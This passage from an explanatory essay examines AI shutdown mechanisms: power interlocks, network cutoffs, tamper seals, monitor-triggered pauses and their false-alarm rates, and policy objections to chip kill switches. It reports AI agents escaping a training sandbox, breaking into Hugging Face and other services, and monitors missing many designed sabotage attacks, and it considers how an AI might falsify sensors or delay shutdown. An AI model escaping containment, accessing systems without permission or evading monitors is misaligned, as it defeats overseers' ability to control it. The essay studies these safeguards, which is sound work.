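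Some future sites may have no utility connection, so a utility could not cut their power. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Developers won't necessarily build all of these plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about their reliability and says further problems could leave AI much more dependent on the grid than many companies hope.

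Even if Congress removed the legal obstacles described in Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), ordering the utility to cut power sooner wouldn't necessarily shut the AI down sooner, so the cut has to happen closer to the servers.

### How a power interlock works

A power interlock supplies electricity only while certain conditions hold. The one in a microwave oven shuts off the microwaves when someone opens the door. Factories use them to stop a machine when a worker opens the guard around its blades.

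An industrial interlock has three main parts. A sensor detects a condition, such as whether a machine's guard is shut. The decision logic, which may be a simple relay or a dedicated safety computer, checks the sensor's signal against a rule. A breaker or a heavy-duty switch called a contactor then connects or disconnects the power.

The contactor makes "off" the default. An electromagnet holds it closed against a spring, and the logic supplies the electromagnet with a small current as long as the condition holds. If the guard opens, the control wire breaks or the logic loses its own power, the current stops and the spring pulls the contacts apart. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, so the interlock is fail-closed.

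If an interlock relies on one sensor, a fault in that sensor could shut down the machine needlessly or miss a real danger. Engineers often fit three sensors and cut the power when at least two signal danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a danger, and the failures are independent. The interlock misses the danger only if at least two sensors miss it, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If each sensor also has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the same calculation gives a 0.03% chance of a needless shutdown. With two sensors, either of which could cut the power, the chance of a missed danger would fall to 0.01%, but the chance of a needless shutdown would rise to about 2%.

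These figures no longer hold if one cause can affect all three sensors. In a factory, that cause might be damp or a bad batch of parts. An AI system that could falsify the sensors' readings would be another common cause, and it would be actively looking for chances to do so.

Machine-safety standards also cover what happens during and after the stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, lets an emergency stop either cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt first. In a data centre, a controlled halt would give other customers time to save their work, but it would also give a hostile system time to act. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, releasing the stop button must not restart the machine; someone has to restart it deliberately. An AI interlock would need the same rule, or a brief shutdown might end before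 anyone found out what went wrong.

It is less obvious what an AI interlock should sense than what a boiler interlock should, because a boiler has a maximum safe pressure that an engineer can look up. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An interlock could avoid this difficulty by checking for a heartbeat signal from an authority, but the authority would then have to judge the AI's behaviour instead.

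### Cutting the power behind the backup supply

Electricity usually reaches a server by way of several pieces of equipment. It comes from the utility to a transfer switch, which can change over to the generators. It then goes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries cover the gap while the generators start, and on to the racks of servers. Cutting the power at different points along this route has very different effects:

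| Where the power is cut | What happens to the servers |
| --- | --- |
| At the utility's connection | Batteries and then generators take over, and the servers run until the fuel is gone |
| Between the generators and the batteries | The servers run until the batteries are empty, typically within minutes |
| Between the batteries and the servers | The servers stop almost immediately |

A utility can cut power only at the first of these points. An interlock at the third works whether the electricity comes from the grid, a diesel generator or an off-grid gas plant. It has to cover every supply to the racks, since data centres commonly run two separate feeds to each rack, and some newer racks contain their own batteries.

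Electrical codes already provide for a switch that cuts power to a computer room. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code gives owners of computer rooms more freedom in how they wire them in return for extra safety measures, including a means of disconnecting all the room's electronic equipment and its ventilation so that firefighters don't have to work around live equipment. If the room has an uninterruptible power supply, the switch must generally disconnect the battery from its load as well. Otherwise, the battery would keep the equipment running after the mains power was cut.

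Operators tend to dislike these emergency power-off buttons, because a visitor who mistakes one for the door release can cut power to everything in the room. The code lets owners of critical operations omit the remote button if they meet several conditions, including having an approved procedure for removing power and qualified staff who are always available to help emergency responders. This exception replaces a button with people, whereas an AI interlock is supposed to replace people with a device. Operators would probably resist the interlock too, because it could also cause an accidental shutdown.

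The emergency button is good evidence that a cutoff behind the batteries is practical. But it also isn't fail-closed, so it isn't evidence that a data centre could tolerate a cutoff that cuts the power whenever a permission is late.

Texas comes closest to legally requiring shutoff equipment. Under a 2025 state law, utilities must have a protocol for curtailing power to customers that use 75 megawatts or more and connect from 31 December 2025, and must install any equipment the protocol needs before connecting them, according to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*. The law also allows utilities to disconnect large noncritical users, such as big data centres, during grid emergencies, pv magazine reports. Its purpose is to prevent blackouts, and it is unrelated to what an AI system is doing, although people call it a "kill switch" law.

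The Texas law may even make a utility shutdown less useful against AI. James Roth of Bloom Energy told ESS News that the risk of sudden shutoffs is "simply unsustainable" for operators who have promised their customers uninterrupted service. Bloom benefits from this worry because it sells equipment for generating power on site, but the more often a utility can cut a data centre off, the more the data centre will spend on being able to run without it.

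### Unplugging the network instead

An operator could leave the servers running and disconnect them from everything else. An isolated system can't send copies of itself to other machines or receive instructions from outside. Unlike cutting the power, disconnection keeps work in progress in memory and lets investigators examine the system while it is still active. Reconnecting also takes less time than restarting thousands of servers.

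Disconnecting the network leaves the system running, and people inside the building may still be dealing with it. The disconnection also has to be complete. A shared data centre may have cables from many telecommunications companies, which is why Colgan and colleagues list compelled disconnection separately from voluntary disconnection. A cooperative operator can unplug its own equipment, but officials working from outside would have to find every company that provides a connection and get each one to act.

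The best argument for having both cutoffs is that they suit different degrees of certainty. An operator who suspects a problem might be willing to cut the network for an hour, but would hesitate to cut the power. If the suspicion is right, the operator can still cut the power, and the system will have had fewer ways to cause harm in the meantime.

### What a seal adds

An interlock is no use if someone has secretly bypassed it. Electricity companies have a similar problem with meters, so they put a small numbered seal on the cover. The seal is easy to break, but a customer who breaks it can't easily hide that from the next technician. A tamper-evident enclosure around an interlock would make it similarly hard to hide tampering with the sensor, the logic or the breaker.

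The US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic equipment shows the difference between evidence of tampering and protection against it. At the second level of physical security, equipment must show signs if someone has tampered with it, for example through seals or special coatings. At the third, equipment with removable covers must also erase the secret keys inside when someone opens them. The erasure doesn't depend on an inspector, but a technician who opens the wrong cover will also trigger it.

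If an inspector checks the seal every 90 days, and tampering is equally likely on any day, a broken seal will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. With daily inspections, the average falls to 12 hours. An AI system can act much faster than that, so seals are better at deterring a company from disabling its interlock in advance than at catching an attack in progress.

Finding a broken seal isn't always enough, either. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals nuclear equipment so that its inspectors can tell whether anybody has used it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew what had happened, but nobody was in a position to act on it, and the reactor there was running again within months.

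### What is new and what is borrowed

Most of the engineering for physical cutoffs comes from other industries. The interlocks and emergency-stop rules come from factories, the cutoff behind the batteries from fire safety, and the seals from nuclear inspection and cryptography. Engineers have used all of these for decades, which is a point in their favour, but they developed them to deal with accidents, thieves and cheating governments rather than AI.

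Proposals made specifically for AI are less detailed. Vermeer's remarks to Hall describe the idea of a cutoff but not a specific design, and Mark Nitzberg's heartbeat would be built into the chips, not the building's power supply. Colgan and colleagues call their paper "a diagnosis rather than a proposal". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, but it would not require a particular method, such as circuit breakers. *Guillotine* (2025), by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, goes further. It is mainly about software and hardware for isolating hostile AI, but it also calls for physical fail-safes like those in nuclear plants, including devices that mechanically disconnect network cables.

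A sealed, default-off interlock behind a data centre's backup supply combines familiar parts that have been proven separately, but it is not an established AI safety product. An operator could find out fairly cheaply whether the parts would work together at a site drawing hundreds of megawatts, without constant false alarms, by trying the interlock on one hall of servers.

### Who else loses power

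The rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' example runs in a data centre where other companies also rent space. Shutting down the whole facility would stop their servers too. Some of those servers may be running a hospital's patient records, a bank's payments or a city's emergency dispatch, and the official or machine cutting the power may not know which ones are.

Hospitals can cope without their computers for a while, but not well. In July 2022, a heatwave knocked out both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group. Staff went back to paper, the group postponed some appointments and operations, and it took weeks to restore everything. Cutting the power on purpose would have been no better for patients.

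South Korea has experienced something closer to a deliberate shutdown. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon directly affected 96 systems. Officials turned off another 551 as a precaution, according to the government's initial count. The precaution may well have been right, but it took down more than five times as many systems as the fire had. Postal banking and digital identity were among the services that stopped, and many systems were still down more than a week later.

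Some of this damage is avoidable. Customers who keep a working copy of their systems at a second site can switch to it, as many cloud customers already do. An operator can also put separate interlocks on separate halls or rows of racks, so that cutting off the AI system doesn't also cut off a hospital's systems in the same building. This is much easier to do during construction than after a dangerous system is running there. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system, and thinks those controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond.

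Shutting down a data centre that runs only AI doesn't affect unrelated tenants, but it does affect the AI's users. If a hospital relies on the model to read scans, even a perfectly targeted shutdown will interrupt its work. Separate wiring can't solve that, so the hospital needs another model or enough radiologists to read the scans.

Cutting power can also disrupt the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second. The northern Virginia events worried grid operators because so much demand vanished at once. If interlocks at many large sites depended on one authority's signal, losing that signal could have the same effect over a wider area. Staggering the shutdowns would disrupt the grid less but leave some servers on for longer.

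## The case for automatic shutdown triggered by monitoring

Licences and power interlocks can stop an AI system, but somebody or something still has to decide when to use them. A breaker can cut off a row of servers almost instantly, but that is little help if the people in charge of it take hours to agree on whether anything is wrong. Supporters of automatic shutdown want to settle part of that question in advance by setting tripwires, which are conditions that trigger an alarm, a pause or a shutdown as soon as monitoring detects them.

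### Deciding before the emergency

An AI agent can take its next step within seconds, while people have to read an alert, find the right colleagues and agree on what it means. OpenAI had this problem on 20 September 2026, when an agent got onto the public internet from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent that. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

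If the automatic stop had worked when the alert fired, the agent would have had about 12 minutes with the chatbot instead of about two hours and 40 minutes, which is a good argument for not waiting for people. But the automatic stop was the part that failed, and HSE would call that a dangerous failure. Regular checks may therefore matter as much as the switch itself. Two days before the incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

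A rule set in advance also takes some pressure off whoever is on duty. Stopping a large training run wastes money and annoys colleagues, so an engineer who isn't sure might reasonably wait for more evidence. A capable AI system could use the kind of deception or persuasion that Colgan and colleagues worry about to keep the engineer waiting. It couldn't use persuasion to change a fixed threshold, although it could try to stay below it.

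Warning signs can also get lost between teams. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. They might well have made the right decision if they had been fully informed, but an automatic shutdown triggered by unauthorised internet access wouldn't have depended on what they knew.

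Automatic shutdown still relies on human judgement, because people choose the conditions that trigger it. They choose them in advance, when they have time to think and nobody is losing money by the minute. The disadvantage is that the equipment will apply a badly chosen rule every time its condition is met.

### From a signal to a stop

A monitoring system compares a signal with a threshold. The signal might be a command the agent has run, a passage of its written reasoning, or a pattern in the model's internal activity. Some thresholds are yes-or-no rules, such as "no connection from this sandbox to the internet". Others depend on a score. For example, a second AI model might estimate the probability that an agent is stealing data, and engineers would choose the score at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more thefts but interrupts more innocent work.

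Crossing the threshold can have milder or more drastic consequences:

| Response | What happens to the AI system | What a person decides | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | It keeps running | Whether to stop it | Some staff time |
| Pause | It stops, but keeps its work | Whether to let it continue | A delay |
| Full stop | It ends, and may lose unsaved work | Whether to start it again | Lost work and a longer interruption |

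A pause lets people confer for as long as they like with the system stopped, whereas an alert leaves it running while they do. Designers can also combine the two by giving staff a fixed time to cancel a pause before it takes effect. Staff can then veto the pause, but the system still stops if nobody responds.

Yes-or-no rules are the easiest to connect to an automatic stop because they leave less to argue about afterwards. For example, a sandbox meant to have no internet access either has or hasn't made an outside connection. RAND's difficulty in finding clear thresholds for a loss-of-control emergency applies much more to scores than to these rules. Still, simple rules cover only the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated.

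### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which fairly simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

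OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Without the rule, a team that couldn't agree would probably leave the agent running while it investigated. The rule should lead the team to pause the agent instead. But the rule isn't fail-closed, because somebody still has to order the pause, and if nobody answers the page, the agent keeps running. The two half-hours could also add up to an hour between detection and pause, which is a long time to leave an agent running when it is already breaking into other computers.

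The rule was already in place when the agent got online in September. If OpenAI ranked that alert among the most severe, staff should have paused the run about two hours before they ended it. So a written deadline may not be enough to make people act on time. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and the incident suggests why it would want them.

By late October, OpenAI had four automated layers of monitoring that ran before humans responded. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, which inspect the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varied a lot between workloads.

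In November, OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), the monitors can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions.

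This works a little like a chip licence, except that the software checks permission for each request and OpenAI is its own licensing authority. It also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all covered requests until the service recovers. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and that the company is extending it to other research.

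A fail-closed design is easier to accept in this setting than in most others. If Control Room goes down by mistake, OpenAI's researchers lose part of their working day, but the outage doesn't cut off a service that a hospital depends on. OpenAI uses a separate, more centralised system for the models it offers to customers, with its own emergency procedures. OpenAI's willingness to risk stopping all its frontier research is therefore good evidence that automatic shutdown is practical inside a laboratory, but not that customers would tolerate it.

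### A day's warning, in hindsight

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but while investigating the incident, OpenAI specifically improved the monitor's ability to catch the types of behaviour involved. The monitor may therefore do worse on the next incident, which OpenAI expects may look different.

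OpenAI had not been running the monitors on those evaluations. It had concentrated them on work it considered riskier, including many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The most basic fix was therefore to monitor more of its activity, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

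A day's warning would also have given people plenty of time to confer. If the claim is right, it is better evidence for monitoring than for taking people out of the decision. Automatic shutdown would have the greatest advantage when the warning came minutes before the damage.

### How much the monitors catch

Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

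That leaves 12 attacks that the monitoring caught in some trials and missed in others. If it caught each of these once in ten trials, its average success rate in a single trial across all attacks was 23%. If it caught each of them nine times, the average was 47%. The commonly quoted figure of 50% is therefore a bit high, because it counts an attack as caught even if the monitoring missed it nine times out of ten.

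The pattern of misses is more worrying than the average detection rate. If every attack had the same 35% chance of detection in each trial, and the trials were independent, the monitor would miss only about one attack in 74 in all ten trials. It actually missed half of them in all ten. The failures therefore weren't just bad luck, and running the same monitor again would probably not help much, though a different kind of monitor might.

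Anthropic's own figures from an earlier test look much better. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a pilot evaluation of the AI model that supervises employees' use of its coding tool. The supervisor caught:

- 91% of 187 artificial cases based on subtle attacks;
- 98% of 46 cases from one set of simulated attacks, and all 37 from another;
- all five real transcripts that researchers had edited to include malicious actions.

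Together that is about 93% of 275 cases. Axios reports on a different set of 40 cases, so neither set of results refutes the other. The gap is most likely because the pilot's cases were easier. Anthropic calls one of the pilot's sets "simple", and the researchers who edited the five transcripts didn't keep revising them in response to a monitor. The pilot also left out the next stage, a filter that discards common false alarms and might discard some real ones too.

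The 93% may be a fair guide to ordinary mistakes by a model that isn't trying to hide anything. The 40 designed attacks are probably closer to what a hostile system would attempt, although they are too few to give a precise rate. Either way, monitoring can trigger a shutdown only for what it detects, so a company that relied on automatic shutdown alone would have no protection against attacks like the 20 that Anthropic's monitoring never detected.

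### Nine real alarms and a thousand false ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose a company's AI handles one million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

The monitor will catch nine of the ten dangerous sessions and flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real, so any particular alarm has less than a 1% chance of being right. False alarms far outnumber real ones because there are so many harmless sessions, even though the monitor wrongly flags only about 0.1% of them.

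Whether automatic stopping is practical depends on how much each alarm stops. If it stops only the flagged session, about one customer in a thousand will be interrupted needlessly, and the company might decide that stopping nine dangerous sessions is worth it. If every alarm shuts down the whole model, the model will go down about every 86 seconds, and nobody will be able to use it. To keep false shutdowns of the whole model to one a year, the company would need a monitor that wrongly flagged only one session in 365 million.

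Sending every alarm to a person doesn't solve the problem either. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms a day would take 168 hours to review, which is the full working day of 21 people. They would also spend nearly all their time finding nothing, and might stop looking carefully. Anthropic sees signs of this among employees who approve commands before its coding tool runs them, and thinks they have become less cautious because the overwhelming majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious.

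The usual solution is a second, more careful check on the alarms from the first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About eight real alarms and ten false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. A person could easily review 18 cases a day, and a company might let the system act on them automatically. However, the two checks together would miss about two dangerous sessions instead of one. The improvement also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both are similar AI models, the results on the 40 attacks give some reason to doubt that it would.

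Anthropic's monitoring works in much the same way. In February, its supervisor was flagging about 10,000 cases a week. AI models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives a newer figure of about 50 cases a week for human review. As of the February report, neither the supervisor nor employees had found any action in real use that would significantly contribute to the serious sabotage the company was looking for. If every flag had triggered a stop, Anthropic would have interrupted its own staff about 10,000 times a week without preventing any known sabotage of this kind.

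A much larger search shows how rare serious incidents can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, just under 2%, and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and nothing else as severe. The scan was deliberately broad, so it would be unfair to call the other flags errors, but they were good enough only for deciding what to examine next, not for triggering a shutdown.

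### Why a pause is easier to automate

A false alarm does less harm if it triggers a pause instead of a full stop. If the company in the example can review a paused session in ten minutes, a mistaken pause delays the customer by ten minutes. A mistaken full stop might lose a day's work or take away a service other people are using. The company can therefore justify pausing on much weaker evidence than a shutdown would require.

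Pausing also keeps the more drastic option open. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and later decided not to resume training the one that had got online. A pause can also end with access restored. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure. The company built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. People made these decisions, and over a much longer period than an automatic pause would need to last, but they could make them without an agent still running in the background.

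Automatic shutdown works better when it stops as little as possible. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs to continue. The operator has to trigger the switch, but an automatic system could use the same levels. One alarm might pause one session, while alarms from many sessions at once might pause the model everywhere. A false alarm in one session would then do little harm, and a wider pause would require evidence that is harder to dismiss.

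Pausing an agent halfway through moving a company's records could still leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Long tasks therefore need safe stopping points, or a way to undo the last few steps. Like an emergency stop, a pause must also last until someone deliberately ends it.

### The five-second pause in Chicago

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses for years, including in markets where computers do much of the trading. In the United States, exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators approved these percentages beforehand, so nobody has to persuade the exchanges during a panic that a halt is justified.

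A much faster halt took place in Chicago during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The price of the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. US regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers became more interested during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

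A committee can't act in five seconds, so this is evidence that a machine-triggered pause can interrupt a fast-moving problem without waiting for people. It also shows the limits of a narrow pause, because many individual shares kept trading elsewhere, some for as little as a cent, and exchanges later had to cancel more than 20,000 trades. An AI company that paused one group of agents could have the same trouble with copies running on other machines, and it couldn't undo a theft of private data afterwards.

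Exchanges also have a much easier monitoring problem. A 7% fall in an index is public and anyone can check it, and the exchange doesn't need to guess what traders intend. Monitoring an AI often requires judging whether an unusual action is sabotage, a mistake or a clever way of doing the job. Companies could copy the exchanges most closely where the trigger is equally easy to measure, such as a forbidden network connection, and use less certain monitoring scores to trigger a short pause.

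## The case against building or relying on shutdown switches

The Chicago exchange could pause trading in E-Mini futures because they traded on its own system. Critics of AI kill switches doubt there is a comparable place to stop AI. Some also think a switch powerful enough to work would be dangerous, because hackers or governments could misuse it, and that customers might not want a chip that contains one.

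### One agent, several companies

A bank's customer-service agent might use one company's model, run on another's cloud servers and send email through a third. If the agent started emailing customers' account details to strangers, the email company could block its account, but the agent would still have the details. The cloud company could shut down the bank's servers, but the model might be running somewhere else. The model's developer could cut off the bank, but if the developer panicked and stopped the whole model, everybody else who uses it would lose it too.

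Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the switch is the wrong metaphor. Baker told Hall that AI involves "a complex ecosystem and web of interconnected technologies", and that boiling the problem down to a single kill switch is "reductive". Baker has the same complaint about calls for a "slowdown".

The problem is worst with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can take the files off its website but can't recall copies already downloaded. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from a British trade body, describes a similar problem with AI that runs on a customer's own equipment, where a remote switch works only if it can reach the device and the customer hasn't disabled it.

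Stopping nearly every copy of a dangerous system may not be enough. Suppose there are 20 copies, and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Stopping 19 of the 20 is a fairly good result if the aim is to keep criminals from using a model, but if the remaining copy can copy itself, it may soon replace the ones that were stopped.

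This is a good argument against promising anyone a single button, but its force depends on where the system is running. NEPIC notes that third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI, and that disconnecting the user or shutting down the data centre works well there. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, reports that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. The models were presumably still running on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped them without anyone else's help. The other services would still have had to find out what the agents had done.

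### Preparing several smaller switches

Eran Kahana, the Stanford research fellow, shares some of Baker's scepticism but still thinks companies can prepare. Kahana would replace the idea of a kill switch with "an ecosystem of actions", and told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

For the bank, this might mean deciding beforehand that the manager on duty can cancel the agent's email account without asking anyone. The bank would also keep an emergency contact at the cloud company and enough staff to answer customers' calls while the agent was off. It would also need a way to notice the emails, and both Kahana and Baker told Hall that better monitoring is key to catching incidents early.

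Supporters of kill switches can accept most of this criticism. They reply that switches should be built in layers, like the MuleSoft product that can halt one request or a company's whole account. MuleSoft's parent, Salesforce, told Axios that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That may be true of the credentials the product controls, but the agent could have other credentials.

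If the authorities in the example with 20 copies had a second, independent way of stopping each copy, also with a 95% chance of success, a copy would have only a 0.25% chance of escaping both methods. The chance of stopping all 20 would rise from 36% to about 95%. But a copy that nobody knows about would escape both, and the second method adds little if the same official has to order both and refuses.

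So I would not treat the lack of a single switch as a reason to build none.

A house has separate shutoffs for gas, water and electricity, and the gas valve is useful even though it controls only one of them. The practical drawback of layered shutdown switches is that somebody has to maintain and test each one, and more companies have to act in an emergency.

### Nvidia's objection to a switch in the chip

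Nvidia rejected kill switches in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Nvidia did not object to optional features that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe.

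The company's best argument is that a flaw in a hardware switch could be permanent, because a software update may not be able to fix it. Good security uses several safeguards so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system, and a hardware switch adds a new way to bring it down.

Although licensed chips would have no "off" command for a hacker to send, an attacker who disabled the licensing authority would eventually shut them down, because the chips would stop as their licences ran out.

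Other parts of Nvidia's argument don't fit the licensing proposals very well. Nvidia warns about secret backdoors and about disabling chips without the user's knowledge, but CNAS and Petrie proposed licences that owners would know about. Nvidia also brings up the Clipper chip, but that device gave officials a way to read private messages, which a licence check doesn't require. Nvidia's list of products that contain its processors includes MRI machines, game consoles and casino machines, while the CNAS proposal covers high-performance chips for data centres. Nvidia also has a financial reason to dislike anything that might put buyers off, since it makes money from every chip it sells.

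Whether a switch does more harm than good depends partly on how well it works. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose a national switch has a 1 in 200 chance each year of going off wrongly, through hacking, error or abuse, at a cost of $100 billion. The expected cost is $500 million a year. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI emergency that would do $2 trillion of damage. A switch that prevented all the damage half the time would save an expected $1 billion a year, so it would be worth having. A switch that worked only one time in five would save an expected $400 million a year, less than its expected cost, so it would be worse than having no switch.

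Supporters reply that the design should be open, so that outside experts can look for flaws before manufacturing makes them permanent. Cryptographers already try to design systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about them except the keys. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends an independent review led by NIST, the US standards agency, before the government requires any controls on chips. Openness has limits, because a buyer can't easily check that a chip with 80 billion transistors matches the published design.

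### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia had a pressing reason to deny that its chips had kill switches, because the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned it on 31 July 2025 over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

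China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and supporting evidence (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Nvidia replied the next day that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Qian, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, 2025).

The denial doesn't seem to have satisfied Beijing. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

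It is hard to know how much of this was due to fear of a hidden switch. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and CSIS points out that Beijing had already used US export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers. Better evidence comes from countries friendly to the United States. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. Rising costs were another reason, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

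In the H20 episode, Nvidia lost Chinese officials' trust over a switch that it says doesn't exist, so refusing to build one may not be enough to reassure buyers. But a government that worried about a rumoured switch is unlikely to worry less if the United States starts requiring a real one.

### The Chip Security Act tracks chips but doesn't stop them

The Chip Security Act, the US bill that caused some of this suspicion, is about smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS, that draft would have given exporters of advanced AI chips 180 days to add a way to verify the chips' location. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied further measures, such as tamper protection or a way to throttle chips, which the government could have made mandatory within two years.

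Supporters say that verifying a chip's location gives nobody the power to disable it. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, quotes a clause under which the Act does not require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

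The Action Fund's preferred method is to time a signal between the chip and a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 0.8 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the signal has travelled at most 160 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 80 kilometres, or about 50 miles, of the server. The software doesn't need access to what the chip is computing, and the chip keeps working wherever it is. For data centres with no outside connection, the bill allows alternatives such as on-site audits.

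I find this reply convincing about the location check itself.

The Action Fund describes the bill as banning kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring them. A later law could still require them, and Petrie's 2024 design would have added licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. Foreign buyers might reasonably worry that chips that now have to report their location will later need a licence too.

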